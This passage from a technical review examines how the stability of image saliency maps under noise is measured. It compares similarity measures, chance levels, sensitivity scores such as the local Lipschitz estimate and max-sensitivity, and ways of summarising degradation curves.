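| 0.2 | 95%, 0.70 | 20%, 0.30 | 58% | 0.63 |
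| 0.3 | 80%, 0.62 | 2%, 0.25 | 41% | 0.61 |

Similarity falls steadily in both groups, but the published curve would be flat, with a slight rise in the middle. If the dropped pairs had the same similarities as the kept ones, the average over all images would fall from 0.60 to 0.44. The same selection happens among the noisy copies of a single image. Of 25 copies, those that keep their class tend to be the ones where the noise disturbed the network least.

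Plotting the retention rate below the curve at least shows that the sample changes. A better remedy is to compute the whole curve on only the images that keep their class at every noise level, so that the sample stays the same, though the result then describes only easy images. A comparison of two networks should use images that keep their class in both. Otherwise, a fragile network's maps could appear more stable simply because more of its hard images were dropped.

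### Requiring similar outputs

Keeping the same top class is a weak requirement. A class score could fall from 12 to 6 and still win if the runner-up had 5. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that two inputs should count as similar only if the model's outputs for them are similar. They define the inputs similar to $x$ as

$$\text{Sim}(x)=\big\{\tilde x:\ |S_c(x)-S_c(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\ \ \|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho\big\}$$

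where $c$ is the class predicted for $x$, and $S_c$ is its score before conversion to a probability. A method is robust if its maps on such inputs are, on average, a short Euclidean distance from the map of $x$.

They object to random noise mainly because the noise level is arbitrary, yet small changes to it have large effects. In their example, the classifier mislabels about half the noisy copies under uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05, and 85% when the range widens to ±0.06. With Gaussian noise at a standard deviation of 0.04, only about 25 of 1,000 copies keep the correct class. A low stability score at such a setting could easily reflect the classifier's weakness more than any fault in the map method.

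Kiourti and colleagues therefore replace noise with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to produce images that the other can't distinguish from real ones. They train a new pair on about 1,500 copies of each test image, with extra terms for the class and its score. This takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a 224 by 224 X-ray. They then test map methods on a well-trained and a badly trained classifier for each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the two classifiers are 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. Their score ranks the methods in the same order for both classifiers, while an older sensitivity score changes the order, ranking Integrated Gradients last for the good CIFAR-10 classifier and fourth for the bad one.

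They take the constant order as evidence that their score isolates the map method from the quality of the model. But their definition uses raw Euclidean distance, which is larger for methods whose maps contain larger numbers, and a ranking driven by the typical size of each method's values could also stay the same across classifiers. The output condition is also looser in practice than in principle. Their illustrated images use δ = 5, and they recommend a high δ to include as many similar images as possible. As printed, the training loss pushes the class score away from its original value until it has fallen by δ. Stability also isn't the only thing that matters, since SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but came last on their faithfulness test.

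The same idea can be applied to a noise sweep without the generative network. An experimenter can keep only the pairs whose class score changed by at most δ and repeat the analysis for several values of δ. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention a similar filter on confidence and leave its effect as an open question. Such a filter would strengthen the selection effect. It rules out a large change in the class score as the explanation for a changed map, but it can't guarantee that the map should stay the same, since two inputs can receive equal scores for different reasons.

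### What each similarity measure detects

In the formulas below, $a$ is the clean map and $b$ the noisy map, each written as a list of $n$ values.

Euclidean distance is

$$\|a-b\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

The distance between the clean map and the noisy map is affected by any change in the values, including a change in overall strength that leaves the pattern intact. It is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit. Because the distance depends on the units of the map, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) scales each map to length one before comparing methods.

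Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two maps. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) writes it as

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a^\top b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity ignores overall strength and detects changes in the relative sizes of the values, with the largest values counting most. For maps of length one, the squared Euclidean distance equals $2(1-\cos)$, so the two measures are equivalent. Subtracting each map's mean first turns the cosine into the Pearson correlation. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017), which deals with maps that predict where people look, similarly interprets correlation as a distance between normalised maps.

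Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank, which suits readers who, as *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) puts it, care more about the ranking of the pixels than about specific values. If there are no ties and the ranks are $r_i$ and $r'_i$, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i (r_i-r'_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Every rank counts equally, so in a map with a few hundred important pixels and 50,000 values near zero, the order of the unimportant pixels largely determines the result. Kendall's correlation, a related measure, counts how many pairs of pixels keep their order.

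SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two maps and averages the results. For one window, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, variances $v_a$ and $v_b$, and covariance $v_{ab}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{C_1+2\,\bar a\,\bar b}{C_1+\bar a^2+\bar b^2}\cdot\frac{C_2+2v_{ab}}{C_2+v_a+v_b}$$

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar scale each map to run from 0 to 1, then compute SSIM over 11 by 11 windows. The constants $C_1=0.01^2$ and $C_2=0.03^2$ prevent division by zero. SSIM detects changes in local pattern, brightness and contrast. If a window keeps its pattern and mean but loses half its contrast, its SSIM falls to about 0.8.

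Top-k overlap considers only the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in each map, $T_k(a)$ and $T_k(b)$:

$$O_k=\frac{|T_k(a)\cap T_k(b)|}{k}$$

The overlap score measures whether the most salient pixels are still the same ones and ignores everything else, including their order. Some papers divide by the number of pixels in at least one of the two sets instead, which gives the Jaccard index. An overlap of 0.5 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.33, so readers need to know which version a paper uses.

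Rank-biased overlap (RBO) averages the overlap over all depths of the ranking and gives more weight to the top:

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}p^{\,j-1}\,O_j$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight declines. Sarkar and colleagues divide the clean image into patches, average each map within each patch, and use RBO with $p=0.9$ to compare the two rankings of patches. This setting gives the top ten ranks about 86% of the weight, although they describe the weighting as nearly uniform. When they replace RBO with Kendall or Spearman correlation in their overall score, the top three of six methods on ResNet-50 stay in the same order, while the bottom three change places.

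### One example under all the measures

The table compares a clean map of five pixels, (5, 4, 3, 2, 1), with four possible noisy maps. SSIM treats the five pixels as one window after scaling, and RBO uses $p=0.9$, with overlap fixed at 1 beyond the fifth rank.

| Measure | (4, 5, 3, 2, 1): top two swapped | (5, 4, 3, 1, 2): bottom two swapped | (10, 8, 6, 4, 2): doubled | (1, 2, 3, 4, 5): reversed |
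|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 1.41 | 7.42 | 6.32 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |
| SSIM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | −0.99 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RBO | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.74 |

For the map with its top two pixels swapped, cosine similarity is 0.98, Spearman correlation is 0.9, top-1 overlap is 0 and top-2 overlap is 1. The most important pixel has changed, but the top two are still the same pair and the values have barely moved. Reporting only one of the overlap scores would therefore make the map look either completely unstable (top-1) or perfectly stable (top-2).

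Euclidean distance, cosine, Spearman and SSIM give the same score for the swap at the top as for the swap at the bottom, while top-1 overlap and RBO give different scores. Doubling every value in the map produces a larger Euclidean distance than reversing the map, even though doubling doesn't change the pattern.

### Absolute values, rescaling and blurring

Experimenters often process the maps before comparing them, which can affect the result as much as the choice of measure. Taking absolute values removes the distinction between pixels that raise the class score and pixels that lower it. For a clean map (5, −4, 3, −2, 1) and a noisy map (5, 4, 3, 2, 1), cosine similarity is 0.27 and Spearman correlation is 0.3. With absolute values, the maps are identical and both measures equal 1.

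Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a similar gap with weight randomisation. They randomised an ImageNet classifier layer by layer from the output down and compared each new map with the original. For Integrated Gradients, the Spearman correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high and a person could still make out the bird. The randomisation disrupted the signs but left much of the visible structure in place. Noise could do the same, so a study of noise should state whether its maps are signed. For a method such as Integrated Gradients, where the sign carries meaning, it should at least report the signed comparison alongside the absolute one.

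Multiplying a map by a positive constant changes only the Euclidean distance and unscaled SSIM. Adding a constant also affects cosine similarity, and adding 10 to every pixel in the example with the top two swapped raises the cosine from 0.98 to 0.999. Min-max scaling, which stretches each map to run from 0 to 1, combines both operations and can make a change appear in the wrong place. Suppose noise changes only the first pixel, turning (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) into (10, 4, 3, 2, 1). After scaling, the maps are (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0) and (1, 0.33, 0.22, 0.11, 0). The first pixel now appears unchanged, while the three middle ones appear to have lost more than half their importance. SSIM falls to 0.83, but every measure based on ranks still gives a perfect score.

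Blurring replaces each value with an average over its neighbours. With a three-pixel window that counts missing neighbours as zero, the maps (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) and (4, 5, 3, 2, 1) become (3, 4, 3, 2, 1) and (3, 4, 3.33, 2, 1). Euclidean distance drops from 1.41 to 0.33, Spearman correlation rises from 0.9 to 0.97, and top-1 overlap rises from 0 to 1. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of averaging can never increase the Euclidean distance between two maps. But blurring also reduces the maps' overall magnitude, so their relative difference can still grow, for example when they differ in broad shape and blurring removes a fine pattern they share. Taking absolute values before blurring can also change the result, because neighbouring values of 3 and −3 would otherwise cancel.

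### What unrelated maps score

A similarity of 0.5 could mean that half the structure survived or that none did. To tell these cases apart, readers need the chance level, the value the measure gives for two unrelated maps.

The chance level for Spearman and Pearson correlation is 0. *Challenging the Black Box* (2024) interprets a Pearson correlation of 0 as random noise and −1 as an inverted map. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale Spearman correlation to $(\rho+1)/2$ so that it runs from 0 to 1 like their other measures, which moves the chance level to 0.5.

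On ImageNet, the paper reports a Spearman score of 0.58 and an SSIM of 0.34 for LIME, and concludes that LIME's ranking of features holds up comparatively well under noise and other changes to the image. But the overall score is the plain average of the reported columns, so the Spearman column must hold rescaled values. The actual correlation is about 0.16 for LIME, and 0.21 for Integrated Gradients, which has a reported score of 0.60. For both methods, the rankings before and after the changes are much closer to unrelated than the published figures suggest.

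The cosine similarity between unrelated maps averages 0 only if positive and negative values balance out. For the absolute values of two independent Gaussian maps, it averages 2/π, or about 0.64, so a cosine of 0.7 between absolute-value maps is weak evidence of stability.

The chance level of SSIM depends on the maps' contrast. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives $C_2/(C_2+v_a+v_b)$ as a ceiling for two windows with zero covariance. With the constants above, this ceiling is 0.01 if both windows have a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.53 if both have a standard deviation of 0.02. A map with a few bright spots on a nearly uniform background consists mostly of low-contrast windows, so it can have a high SSIM with an unrelated map of the same kind. Grainy maps have high contrast everywhere, so their SSIM is not raised in this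 way.

Binder and colleagues point out that grainy maps do well under weight randomisation, where low similarity counts as a success, without being informative. They also show that normalising the maps doesn't remove this effect. In a noise sweep, low similarity counts as a failure, so graininess would lower a map's score.

The chance level for top-k overlap is $k/n$, or 0.02 for the top 1,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 map. The chance level for RBO on $m$ segments is $(1-p^m)/(m(1-p))$, because two unrelated rankings have an expected overlap of $j/m$ at depth $j$.

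| Measure | Value for unrelated maps |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, signed maps of length one | 1.41 |
| Cosine similarity, signed maps | 0 |
| Cosine similarity, absolute values of Gaussian maps | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0 |
| Spearman correlation rescaled as (ρ+1)/2 | 0.5 |
| SSIM | at most 0.01 with high contrast, 0.53 with low contrast |
| Top-k overlap, 1,000 of 50,176 pixels | 0.02 |
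| Jaccard index, same pixels | 0.01 |
| RBO at p = 0.9, 100 segments | 0.10 |
| RBO at p = 0.9, 20 segments | 0.44 |

With only five items, the chance level of RBO is 0.82, which puts the 0.90 in the worked example in a different light.

These are averages, and single pairs can differ greatly from them if the maps contain little detail. Two unrelated 7 by 7 Grad-CAM maps have 49 values each, so their correlation has a standard deviation of at least 0.14. Real maps may also share structure that doesn't depend on the image, such as weak gradients at the border. The safest approach is to measure the chance level directly by comparing each clean map with the noisy maps of other images, using the same method and noise level.

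### Small shifts in position

All the pixel-by-pixel measures compare each location in one map only with the same location in the other. If every salient pixel in a thin outline moves two pixels to the left, top-k overlap can fall to zero even though a person would see the same outline. Kamath and colleagues argue that top-k overlap therefore exaggerates fragility, so much that random noise looks like a strong attack on the map.

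Grad-CAM is a likely example. In Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's ImageNet results, it has a rescaled Spearman correlation of 0.97 but a Jaccard index of only 0.31 for the top 100 values. If the benchmark copies the Grad-CAM map into three colour channels, those 100 values cover about 33 pixels, a spot roughly six pixels wide at the peak of the map. Moving the peak by six pixels would eliminate the overlap but barely change the ranking elsewhere. That is a small shift, since each cell of the original 7 by 7 grid is 32 pixels wide.

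The alternative that Kamath and colleagues propose, LENS, accepts near misses. Let $N_w(T)$ be the set of pixels at most $w$ steps from a pixel in $T$ horizontally and vertically, so $w=1$ gives each salient pixel a 3 by 3 window. They define

$$\text{LENS-precision}=\frac{|T_k(a)\cap N_w(T_k(b))|}{k},\qquad \text{LENS-recall}=\frac{|N_w(T_k(a))\cap T_k(b)|}{k}$$

Precision is the share of the clean map's top pixels that have a top pixel of the noisy map nearby, and recall is the same share with the maps swapped. With $w=0$, both equal the ordinary overlap. For rank correlations, both maps are blurred before Spearman or Kendall is computed as usual.

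For one flower photograph altered to attack its map, the overlap of the top 1,000 pixels was 0.14, while LENS-precision was 0.37 with 3 by 3 windows and 0.62 with 5 by 5 windows. Other tests used random noise that shifts every pixel up or down by a fixed amount, on ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and 7 by 7 windows. Some of these networks had adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. DeepLIFT, listed in the table below, scores pixels by comparing the network's activity with its activity for a reference image.

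| Training | Map method | Top-k overlap | LENS, 7 by 7 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Input gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary | DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary | Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Adversarial | Input gradient | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial | DeepLIFT | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Adversarial | Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.73 |

The paper labels the last column precision in one place and recall in another. Under either label, tolerating small shifts changes the conclusions. By top-k overlap, the input gradient is more than twice as stable in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one, but by LENS the gap is small. Integrated Gradients is more stable in the ordinary network by top-k overlap, but slightly more stable in the adversarially trained one by LENS.

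However, wider windows also raise the score expected by chance. If 1,000 salient pixels are scattered at random over a 224 by 224 image, their 7 by 7 windows cover about 62% of it, so an unrelated map would score about 0.62. The chance score is 0.39 with 5 by 5 windows and 0.16 with 3 by 3 windows. If both measures are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1, Integrated Gradients in the ordinary network scores 0.25 on each, assuming the top 1,000 pixels are used, so the entire improvement from 0.26 to 0.71 could be due to chance. DeepLIFT in the adversarially trained network still rises from 0.55 to about 0.93, which suggests that its salient pixels moved only slightly. In real maps, salient pixels cluster, so their windows overlap and cover less of the image. The true chance level is therefore probably below 0.62, but a LENS score is hard to interpret without knowing that level.

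Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps made before and after noise or an attack. They reported that 70% of responses agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k overlap, but the way they counted responses favoured LENS. A response counted for top-k only if the participant preferred the original map, and for LENS if the participant preferred the altered map or saw no difference. Someone who guessed between the two maps would have been counted for LENS at least half the time.

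The appropriate tolerance depends on what the map is for. A three-pixel shift hardly matters if the map is used to check whether a classifier relies on the dog or the grass. On an X-ray where the finding is only a few pixels wide, the same shift could move the salient region off the finding entirely, and a LENS score with 7 by 7 windows would not reflect the change.

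## Sensitivity scores from a small neighbourhood of the image

The most widely used stability scores measure how much the saliency map changes within a small neighbourhood of the clean image, rather than along a degradation curve. Each score is the largest or average change across images sampled from that neighbourhood, so a higher value means a less stable map.

### The local Lipschitz estimate

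A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, applied this idea to maps near a single image:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{x'\in N(x)}\frac{\|M(x)-M(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

The neighbourhood $N(x)$ is a box in which each input value can change by up to 0.1. Bayesian optimisation searches this box, using the results so far to choose the next point to try. The budget is 200 evaluations, or 40 for slow methods such as LIME. For data where small continuous changes make no sense, such as categorical data, the neighbours come from the test set.

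The search was too slow to run over a whole dataset of 224 by 224 images, so they tried it on only a few. For one photograph of a bull mastiff, it found a nearly identical image whose gradient map looked very different, although the class probability fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

Dividing by the distance between the two images makes pairs at different distances comparable, because a larger change in the image can justify a larger change in the map. This fails for ReLU networks, whose gradient maps jump by a fixed amount at a switching point, however small the step across it. If the jump has length 0.01, the ratio is 10 for a step of 0.001 and 1,000 for a step of 0.00001. The ratio has no upper limit, so the reported value depends on how close the search came to a switching point.

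With random noise of fixed strength, the denominator is almost constant. At σ = 0.1 on a 224 by 224 colour image, the noise has a Euclidean length of about 38.8, which varies by only about 0.07 between draws. The estimate is therefore approximately the largest change in the map divided by 38.8.

### Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the denominator and fix the radius $r$ of the neighbourhood instead:

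$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x,r)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|M(x')-M(x)\|$$

This value stays finite as long as the map's values are bounded. A jump of 0.01 counts as 0.01, wherever the switching point is. In the experiments, they scale each map to length one, draw 50 random points from a box of ±0.1 around the image, and keep the largest distance. They then average these largest distances over 50 images.

For comparison, unrelated signed maps of length one are typically 1.41 apart. On ImageNet, the gradient multiplied by the image scored 1.16, guided backpropagation 1.09 and Integrated Gradients 0.93. For a single pair of maps, a distance of 1.16 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.33. SmoothGrad cut these scores by roughly half or more. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant map would also get the best score on this measure.

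Average sensitivity uses the mean of the sampled distances instead of the maximum. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, computes both from the same random draws of uniform noise between $-r$ and $r$. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends also checking the maximum, because an acceptable average can hide a single large deviation. Some papers still rely on the average, such as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), which uses it to support a new map method.

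### Relative stability

A map should change if the model starts to process the image differently, even when the predicted class stays the same. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a small network trained on points arranged in circles. Some noisy copies of a point keep its class, but their internal representations are close to those of the other class. The paper therefore proposes three scores, which compare the change in the map with the change in the input, the model's internal representation and its output, respectively.

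Relative input stability (RIS) is

$$\text{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{M(x)-M(x')}{M(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The divisions inside the norms are elementwise, so each change is measured as a percentage. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero when the two inputs are nearly identical. Relative representation stability (RRS) replaces $x$ and $x'$ in the denominator with their activations in a hidden layer. Relative output stability (ROS) uses the plain distance between the class scores before conversion to probabilities as the denominator, $\max(\|h(x)-h(x')\|_p,\epsilon_{\min})$. All three scores use only noisy copies that keep the predicted class.

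Percentage changes make methods with large and small map values comparable, but they give the most weight to the least important pixels. A pixel whose saliency rises from 0.001 to 0.003 contributes a change of 2, while one that falls from 0.5 to 0.4 contributes only 0.2. If a pixel's saliency is zero, as it is for every black pixel under Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, the percentage change is undefined. The constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps the denominator of the score from being zero. In RIS, black pixels also cause a division by zero inside the denominator's norm. Software for images would need further constants, and their size could strongly affect the result.

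ROS is least reliable when the output barely changes. Suppose a model has a single output score, and noise changes it by normally distributed amounts. Among 50 noisy copies, the smallest change is on average about a thirtieth of the mean change. If the map changes by similar amounts in all 50, the maximum comes from the copy whose output changed least, and ROS is typically more than 30 times the ratio of the mean map change to the mean output change. If the output changes by less than $\epsilon_{\min}$, that arbitrary constant determines the denominator. The problem is probably milder for a classifier with 1,000 classes, because it is rare for all 1,000 scores to stay nearly constant at once.

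A different weakness of RRS is that it requires choosing a layer. Agarwal and colleagues use the only hidden layer of their network, but an image classifier may have dozens. Early layers respond mostly to the noise itself and late layers mostly to its effect on the classification, so the same map could look stable relative to one layer and unstable relative to another.

They tested the scores only on tabular data about credit, bail and income, with 50 noisy copies for each of 100 test points. The noise is written as $\mathcal N(x, 0.05)$, so σ is 0.05 if the second number is a standard deviation and 0.22 if it is a variance. SmoothGrad was the most stable method by RRS and ROS, on average 12.7% ahead of the others. Every method had a lower median RIS than RRS or ROS, but this is weak evidence about the maps because the three denominators are in different units.

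### Relation to the degradation curve

Average sensitivity corresponds to one point on a degradation curve that uses uniform noise and measures change in the map by Euclidean distance. With $r = 0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.058. The score gives the height of the curve at that point, but doesn't show how the map changes at weaker or stronger noise.

With a very small radius, the scores describe only the start of the curve, which can be misleading. If all the important ReLU units were 0.1 away from their switching boundaries, as in the earlier example, a score with a small radius would be zero, yet about 16% of the units would switch at σ = 0.1. Two methods can also have the same score near the image but diverge as the noise increases, for example if one map soon stops changing and the other continues to change.

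Scores that search for the worst case can rank maps in the opposite order to the curve. In a smooth network, the local Lipschitz estimate for the gradient map approaches the largest curvature in any direction as the neighbourhood shrinks. Suppose network A has a curvature of 1 in each of 10,000 directions, and network B has a curvature of 10 in one direction and none elsewhere. The Lipschitz estimate is lower for A (1) than for B (10), but by the earlier formula for weak noise, the typical change is larger for A's map (100σ) than for B's (10σ).

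### The radius and the number of draws

A radius of 0.1 can describe very different neighbourhoods, depending on whether it limits each pixel value or the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses a Euclidean radius of 0.1 for the local Lipschitz estimate, while Yeh and colleagues limit the change in each pixel value to ±0.1. The table applies both settings to a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values.

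| Setting | Typical change per value | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean radius of 0.1 | at most 0.00026 | at most 0.1 |
| Uniform noise within ±0.1 | 0.058 | 22.4 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 38.8 |

A Euclidean change of 0.1, spread over all the image's values, changes each by less than a tenth of one grey level on the 0–255 scale, so saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase it. A score with that radius and a test with visible noise examine separate regions that differ in scale by a factor of nearly 400. The box used by Yeh and colleagues contains visible noise, so a "small neighbourhood" can include changes that a person could see.

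The Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity are both defined as a maximum over the whole neighbourhood, but a finite number of draws gives only a lower bound on that maximum. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* uses 30 draws. In the single-unit model from earlier, with equal-sized weights and unscaled maps, the worst perturbation within a box of ±$r$ changes the map, to first order, about 270 times as much as the largest change found in 50 uniform random draws. Using 5,000 draws would raise the estimate by only about 50%.

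The number of draws also affects comparisons between papers. In the same model, the largest change found in 200 draws is typically 28% greater than in 30, for the same map and network. Real networks have many units, so the gap between random draws and the true worst case may be smaller, but a nearby image could still have a very different map even when random draws give a low score. For map methods that allow it, a gradient-based search should give a higher lower bound on the worst case than random draws.

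If a network's curvature is spread over many directions, random draws all change the map by similar amounts. The sampled maximum is then close to the average, so reporting both adds little information.

### The scale of the map

Multiplying a map by 10 multiplies its Lipschitz estimate by 10. It does the same to max-sensitivity unless the experimenter rescales the maps first. For SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a Lipschitz constant of $G/(2\sigma)$, where $G$ is the model's largest gradient and σ is the amount of smoothing. Doubling all the class scores leaves every predicted class unchanged but doubles $G$ and therefore the constant, which weakens the guarantee.

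Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's estimate depends on the pixel scale for gradient maps, although they call it unitless. Changing the scale from 0–1 to 0–255 makes gradients 255 times smaller and distances between images 255 times larger, so the estimate drops by a factor of 65,025. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which cancels the change in the gradient, so its estimate drops by a factor of only 255. Suppose the estimates on the 0–1 scale are 10 for the gradient and 5 for Integrated Gradients. On the 0–255 scale they become 0.00015 and 0.02, and the gradient now appears far more stable than Integrated Gradients. Agarwal and colleagues consider a Lipschitz ratio close to 1 ideal, but a value of 1 has no special meaning if the pixel scale can change the ratio this much. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use the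 estimate only for comparisons.

Scaling maps to length one avoids this, and readers should check whether an experiment did so. For the gradient multiplied by the image, Yeh and colleagues report a max-sensitivity on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, of 0.56 in one table and 2.32 in another. Two maps of length one can't be more than 2 apart, so the second value must come from maps on a different scale.

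Rescaling also hides changes in the map's overall strength. If the original map is almost zero everywhere, rescaling amplifies tiny values that may not matter in practice.

### Agreement with human gaze

Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot (2022), in *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI*, tested whether a Lipschitz-type score could replace human judgements of map quality. They took 50 images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly and made 40 copies of each for every type of distortion (Gaussian noise, blur, brightness shifts and changes of perspective), giving 2,000 images per type. The noise ranged from σ = 0.05 to 0.39 on the 0–1 scale, although their printed procedure discards draws beyond one standard deviation, which would nearly halve these levels.

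They compared Grad-CAM with two methods from their own group. FEM combines the unusually strong responses in the last convolutional layer, and MLFEM does the same at 16 depths and merges the results. For each distorted image, they computed the Lipschitz ratio and the map's agreement with a human attention map. They then correlated the two. These are the correlations for images that kept their class, with agreement measured by Pearson correlation:

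| Distortion | FEM | MLFEM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Brightness shift | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Perspective | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

Zhukov and colleagues conclude that the Lipschitz score can be used when no human data is available, except for brightness shifts. But a high Lipschitz ratio indicates an unstable map, so the positive correlations mean that less stable maps agreed better with human attention, which is the opposite of what a useful quality score should show.

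Noise strength could explain the positive sign if the correlations combine results from several noise levels. Stronger noise increases the denominator of the ratio, which lowers the score, and may also damage the map and reduce its agreement with human attention. The score and the agreement would then fall together even if stability had nothing to do with quality. The size of the changes in the Lipschitz ratio supports the claim about the denominator. The table compares the reported change at each step with the fall expected if the map differed from the clean one by the same amount at every noise level.

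| Increase in σ | FEM | Grad-CAM | Fall if the map difference stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 40% | 36% | 50% |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 29% | 30% | 33% |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 23% | 14% | 25% |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.25 to 0.29 | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| 0.29 to 0.34 | 7% | 8% | 14% |
| 0.34 to 0.39 | 12% | 10% | 13% |

Zhukov and colleagues assume that the ratio should level off for a stable method. However, the growing denominator alone could cause most of this levelling off. Correlating the score with human agreement at a single noise level would remove this problem.

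The human data has limits too. The attention maps come from people who moved a mouse to reveal parts of an image in sharp detail while exploring it freely, with no classification task. MLFEM has an advantage on this test because it merges its layers with a small network trained to reproduce such maps. A map can also match where people look without reflecting what the classifier uses.

Other comparisons also give little reason to treat stability as a substitute for quality in general. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) rated maps for time series with six scores, including max-sensitivity and a measure of faithfulness, and report that all six were independent of one another. Yeh and colleagues measured a map's error in predicting how the output changes when square patches are removed. On ImageNet, the method designed to minimise this error had the lowest, 0.04, but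 also the worst max-sensitivity, 1.33. On MNIST, it was best on both measures.

### Tests of the scores themselves

Checking a stability score directly would require knowing how stable the correct explanation is, and nobody knows the correct explanation for a neural network. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a framework that tests the score's reliability instead. It makes small changes to the image or the network that leave the prediction nearly the same, and checks whether the score also stays about the same. It then makes disruptive changes and checks whether the score changes. A score that passes both tests could still consistently measure the wrong thing.

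Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, report that MetaQuantus produced no clear conclusions about max-sensitivity or the local Lipschitz estimate. They designed two tests with known answers and applied them to max-sensitivity and average sensitivity. For the first, they trained a decision tree on 50,000 synthetic images of simple shapes and computed exact explanations from each image's path through the tree. Both scores were 0, meaning perfect stability, which was the correct answer by the test's design.

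That answer assumes that a correct explanation must be stable. But if noise changes the path an image takes, the exact explanation should also change, and a good stability score should reflect that. A score of 0 may therefore mean only that the noise was too weak to change the path.

The second test replaced the explanations with Gaussian noise and the predictions with random numbers. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that neither score showed that the random explanations were unstable, and they call both scores unreliable. This is surprising if the test drew a new random map for every noisy image, because two such maps scaled to length one would be about 1.41 apart, further than the 1.16 that Yeh and colleagues found for the gradient on ImageNet. If the test instead kept the same random map for all copies of an image, the maps were stable, though meaningless. The result may also depend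 on the threshold for calling a map unstable, since neither score has a fixed upper limit unless the maps are rescaled.

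## Condensing a degradation curve into a single score

A study of six map methods on four networks produces 24 degradation curves for each type of noise. To rank the methods, researchers reduce each curve to a single summary score. Curves with very different shapes can have the same score, and two reasonable ways of computing the score can rank the same pair of curves in opposite orders.

### Ways to summarise a curve

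The normalised area under the curve is the average similarity between σ = 0 and the strongest noise level in the sweep, $\sigma_{\max}$:

$$\bar D=\frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}}\int_0^{\sigma_{\max}}D(\sigma)\,d\sigma$$

A sweep measures only a few noise levels, so the usual calculation joins the points with straight lines and takes the area under them. The area is 1 if the map never changes.

The mean over fixed levels is the average similarity across the tested noise levels. When the levels are evenly spaced, the mean weights them all equally, while the area under the curve gives the first and last levels half the weight of the others. When the spacing is uneven, the mean gives more weight to the part of the range with the most levels.

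The initial slope is the similarity lost per unit of σ at the start of the sweep. It describes the same low-noise range as the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity with a small radius.

The tolerated noise level is the σ at which similarity first falls below a chosen threshold. A user can compare it directly with the noise of a particular camera.

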